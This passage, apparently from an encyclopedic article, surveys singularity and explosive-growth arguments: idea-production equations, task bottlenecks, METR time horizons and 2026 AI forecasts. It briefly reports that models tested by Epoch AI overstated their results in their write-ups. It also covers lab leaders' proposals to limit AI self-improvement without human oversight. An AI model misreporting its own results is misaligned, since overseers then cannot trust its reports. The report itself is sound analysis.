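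The tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way in 2014, but weaker evidence about when one might come. Nordhaus got his dates by extending slow trends in a straight line, although in his simulation the change is slow at first and then very fast. The elasticity can also change. In his example of an aircraft, output per pilot doubles when the crew falls from two to one, but becomes infinite when it falls from one to none. Computers up to 2014 mostly helped people do their jobs, and an elasticity near 1 describes that period. If machines can do whole jobs without anyone present, including inventing things, the old estimates of the elasticity will be too low.

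### Whether the rupture has already happened

The clearest break in these writers' data is in the past, though most of them look for one in the future. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed, as a "semi-crank pet notion", that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and had ended by the close of 1918. He argued that the period matched the usual description of a Singularity. Technology grew in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Daily life changed beyond recognition, railways and telegraphs removed old limits of distance, and people worked as parts of machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information and kept expanding.

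DeLong took up the idea in a 2017 Equitable Growth post, *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*. He argued that before 1800 the economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background, but that since about 1750 it has driven everything else. In the richest places, few people still farm, spin, dig or build by hand, as nearly everyone once did. He wrote that these changes became possible between 1750 and 1870, and that the next century and a half set the pattern of modern life. But he estimated that at least a quarter of the world's people still lived much like their pre-industrial ancestors.

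Roodman's results support them on the facts, since the three figures that were most improbably high under his model were those for 1820, 1870 and 1913. Whether the change counts as a Singularity depends on the definition. It would not meet Vinge's, because no superhuman mind was involved, unless one accepts Shalizi's point about bureaucracies. It comes much closer to Kurzweil's definition, a period when technology transforms human life irreversibly, although it took more than a century and world output never grew by more than a few per cent a year.

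If they are right, such a transformation can happen without growth going to infinity, and people can live through one while thinking it is still to come. Henry Adams lived through the decades Shalizi has in mind, but expected the great change in 1921.

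## Whether AI that does research would restart the acceleration (2017 to 2026)

Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. AI might restart it. If machines can do research, a richer society can build more researchers whatever its birth rate. A company can copy a trained AI system in minutes, whereas a human scientist needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education.

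Kurzweil extends a historical curve, but this argument, like Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, depends on a mechanism. It could be wrong even if all of Kurzweil's charts were accurate, because extra research might bring too little improvement, or some essential part of the work might still need people.

### The equation for new ideas

Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort, such as the number of people doing research. In the version of the standard equation that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use in *Explosive growth from AI automation*,

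growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−φ),

where c, λ and φ are positive constants. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Growth stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^φ, which means that A rises in proportion to R^(λ/φ). The ratio

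r = λ/φ

measures the returns to research. While growth is steady, each doubling of research effort goes with r doublings of technology.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software. If it becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With H for the number of computers, R = H · A, and the equation becomes

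growth rate of A = c · H^λ · A^(λ−φ).

For a fixed number of computers, this is Roodman's growth equation with B = λ − φ. If r is above 1, B is positive and improvement accelerates towards a finite-time singularity. If r is exactly 1, B is zero and improvement is exponential. If r is below 1, B is negative and improvement fades.

The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year and λ is 1.

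| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 12 | 48 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 12 | 192 |

When r is 2, each doubling produces twice as many AI researchers but makes ideas only 1.41 times as hard to find, so the growth rate rises by 41%. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Real software must have some limit, but even five doublings would make it 32 times as efficient in under three years.

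When r is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of researchers but makes ideas four times as hard to find, so progress slows. Software would still be 11 times as efficient after ten years, but by then it would be improving by only about 9% a year.

The value of λ affects how quickly the doublings happen. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.25, r is still 2, but the infinitely many doublings take 75 months instead of 41.

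### How much harder ideas are getting to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues tried to measure this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Erdil and Besiroglu take from the paper an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, which means that doubling research effort raises productivity by only 25%.

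Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r, the number of density doublings per doubling of research effort, was about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find in a field where r is well above 1, so this difficulty alone doesn't show that AI research must fade too.

For AI software, nobody knows r with any precision. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on a common scale and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold every year. If that rate is steady, r is above 1 only if research effort has been growing less than sixfold a year. Research effort includes staff and the computers they use for experiments, and outsiders have no complete record of either.

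Revenue gives a very rough idea, since it helps pay for both. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. If research effort had grown at the same rate as revenue, r would be about 1.2 using the 2025 figure and 0.9 using the 2026 figure. The true value could easily be above or below 1.

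A smaller study found slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the published training recipes and public text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or just under twofold a year. With research effort doubling every year, r would then be about 0.9.

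Their largest training runs used a tiny fraction of the computing that leading models need, and companies may keep their best methods secret, so the sixfold estimate may still be right for the leading labs. Either way, a large share of the progress came from data, and AI that does research could speed up that part only if it can find, filter or write better training data itself.

Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, improving software is not enough by itself,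 because the AI systems doing research would all be competing for the same computers.

### When machines can also build machines

Software research needs an r above 1 to accelerate by itself. The economy as a whole could accelerate with a much lower r if AI and robots could do nearly all work, including building more computers and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A · K^β,

where K is the stock of machines and β shows how much output rises when people build more of them. Doubling the machines adds β doublings of output. Doubling research effort eventually adds r more. The economy can therefore more than double its output by doubling everything it invests in if

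r + β > 1.

In that case growth is hyperbolic, because each round of investment makes a proportionally larger one possible. With r at 0.32, this requires β to be above 0.68.

People now do most of the work, and owners of capital receive about 40% of American income, which suggests a β of about 0.4. The sum is 0.72, so investment alone does not make growth accelerate. If machines could replace people everywhere, a second set of factories and robots should produce as much as the first, and β would be 1. Doubling all investment would then multiply output by 2^1.32, or 2.5. If scarce land and energy kept β at 0.6, the same doubling would multiply output by only 1.9, and growth would slow.

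Even without new ideas, cheap digital workers could make the economy grow very fast. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that about $15,000 of computing would match the processing speed of a human brain. In their model, if software could use that computing as well as a brain does, an economy that invested a fifth of its output, an ordinary share for a Western country, would grow by about 30% a year. But their estimate of the brain's speed could be ten times too low. Each digital worker would then cost $150,000, and 30% growth would be unlikely. They also left out the cost of robots.

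### Tasks that still need people

All of these results assume that machines can do everything, or almost everything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones examine what happens before machines reach that point. They distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. They classify Kurzweil's forecast as Type I.

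If machines take over research completely, the authors find a Type II explosion under the same condition as above, r greater than 1. The result changes if some research tasks still need people and nothing else can substitute for those tasks. If AI takes over nine of ten equal tasks, for example, the human researchers can all move to the tenth, and research speeds up tenfold but no further.

Automation can also continue forever without causing explosive growth. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the same researchers divide their time among fewer tasks. The effort on each task rises by about 11% a year, so research effort grows exponentially at a steady rate. Aghion and colleagues simulate a similar process for ordinary production. The automated share of the economy's tasks approaches 100%, yet growth stays near 2% a year and workers still earn about two thirds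 of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on goods that aren't automated.

The conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If it is exactly 1, automating half of production and half of research can be enough for a Type II explosion. The paper treats an elasticity below 1 as the natural case, because above 1 ordinary investment would make the economy explode even without further automation, and this has not happened.

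A jump in the level of output can still produce very fast growth for a while. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, machines can do an almost unlimited amount of work on 90% of tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output then rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 16.6% a year if the change took thirty years, or 4.7% if it took a century. This scenario needs far more computing power than existed in 2023, when Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

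### The bottleneck objection in 2026

Most economists expect the slow tasks to matter for a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti compare the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. Coey writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that their paper suggests AI will have raised output by 4% by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. But in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that growth in American income per person, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates almost every weak link.

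The economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, though they accept that AI's abilities are exploding and will continue to do so. They suggest thinking first about how rich people will be. Growth of 4.7% a year would double income in 15 years, which would already be extraordinary. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

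Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly and in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces, and not mainly on human company, scarce land or jobs too messy to automate.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks by AI don't destroy much of the gain.
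- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If someone gave each assumption a 70% chance and treated them as independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. But the assumptions are not independent, since AI good enough to automate most jobs would probably automate much research as well. The last assumption may not be necessary, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of digital workers, output grows by 30% a year with no improvement in technology. The objection about spending is the strongest of the five because it applies even if AI can do almost every job cheaply.

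The slow tasks matter more in some fields of research than in others. In medicine, trials can take far longer than design, as they did for Moderna's vaccine. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where research doesn't require a laboratory and a computer can often check the result.

AI research falls in between, because it needs no patients but does need large training runs. More efficient software reduces the computation each run needs, so the same computers can handle more experiments. That helps less if researchers can test a method only at the largest scale, because the largest scale grows too. If experiments limit progress this way, adding more AI researchers would bring smaller and smaller gains, and their λ would be low.

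Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who cite bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth the bottleneck would still allow. A shortage that appears after output has grown a hundredfold doesn't prevent an explosion. They also doubt that regulation would hold back AI for decades, since countries would gain so much by using it. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both workers and machines out, and Parliament eventually lifted the bans. But keeping a technology from spreading abroad is different from limiting how a country's own hospitals or courts use it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about one half, and warn against putting much confidence in that number.

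### What AI systems can do

METR's measure of AI progress, the length of task that a system completes half the time, rose faster after 2024. It had been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 METR revised its tests, removing faulty tasks and raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that, on the revised tests, task lengths were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months.

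The percentage growth rate therefore rose, but only once, which is not enough to distinguish a hyperbola from a faster exponential. The post attributes much of the change to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and software rewards success. Companies had spent little on this training, so they could increase spending on it very quickly. The post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of the budget.

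A system that succeeds half the time also needs someone to check its work. METR also publishes a time horizon for tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the abilities most useful in AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. The time-horizon trend therefore becomes less reliable just when it would be most useful for telling whether progress is still accelerating.

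### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI directly tested the decisive ability, which is inventing new methods. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

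One task cannot show how much AI helps with the rest of a researcher's job, such as writing code and running experiments. Helping researchers also differs from replacing them. If AI doubles research effort once and λ is 0.5, software improves 41% faster at first, but the gain shrinks as ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution keeps growing as the software improves.

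The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks this has begun. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab, and this estimate is the main reason the group now expects much faster progress than before.

Outsiders find such estimates hard to check. METR had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant.

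Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it objected that the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse and badly framed. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. AI has improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

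In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. A few years of such data, combined with figures for algorithmic progress, would allow a much better estimate of r.

### Output and productivity so far

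National accounts show no comparable acceleration. The world economy is still growing at about 3% a year, and American income per person at about 2%, close to its average for the past century and a half. In a November 2026 note about his work at Google DeepMind, Imas writes that AI agents' abilities have risen exponentially while the broader economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged". He thinks this is partly because economic change depends on how well agents work together inside organisations, which few tests measure.

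Todd's figures show the AI industry's revenue growing at faster rates each year: 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total could accelerate without either company growing at a faster rate. Suppose one company starts with sales of 10 and triples them every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined sales are 11, 40, 190 and 1,270, so total growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold, although each company grows at a constant rate. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue. If it can, the industry's growth will really have become faster.

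The flat national figures are weak evidence against a later explosion. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and in the models above growth explodes only once machines do almost everything. The effect may also be too small to see at first. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. On the "modest" path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then, and growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. On the "extreme" path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. The paper doesn't estimate how likely each path is. In its survey of American adults, the median answers fitted the middle path, on which AI raises output by 8%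 by 2030.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Everyone who wrote the AI Futures Project's November update thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

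| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Panel of experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| Moll and Imas | Economic growth above 10% a year | Extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years |
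| Erdil and Besiroglu | Economic growth of 30% a year or more | About even odds by 2100 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could replace the best AI researchers in 2027 while economic growth stays below 10% for another decade, if hospitals, building sites and courts change slowly. The panel's milestone is also demanding, because one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. But its members assumed the milestone would come this century when they gave their dates, so their unconditional dates would be later. The panel answered in April and May, before some of the year's largest advances.

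These differences can't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project gives a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A system that could do that would pass the panel's test about twenty years before the panel's median date. The two groups therefore disagree about how soon AI will become this capable, as well as about how fast the economy will respond.

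*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay in Asterisk, suggests that the two groups still disagree widely, even when they have an incentive to agree, because they start with different beliefs about how often historical trends break. An economist who looks back on 150 years of 2% growth needs far more evidence to expect 20% than someone who starts from the idea-production equation and thinks machines will soon do all the research. Anton Korinek, an economist who now leads research at Anthropic, takes the equation seriously. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports his warning that fully automated AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

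On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman named no date and said he could not confidently predict even what would happen in 2029. He expected AI to cure the common cold and perhaps to design a space elevator. He also said that GDP might fall while people's lives improved greatly, because AI would make so many things cheap. Economists adjust output for prices, so cheaper goods alone would not reduce real GDP, but official figures miss much of the value of things that become free.

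Altman's company benefits when people expect a great deal of AI, which is a reason to discount the claim. His call for limits is harder to dismiss as salesmanship. He said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if AI began to improve itself without human help, and wanted limits on "how fast and how far" this could go. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed in November that each lab stop at agreed levels of capability until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. He favoured measuring capability by how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan agrees that labs must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but thinks this measure is not sufficient alone. The measure leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models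 kept getting more capable.
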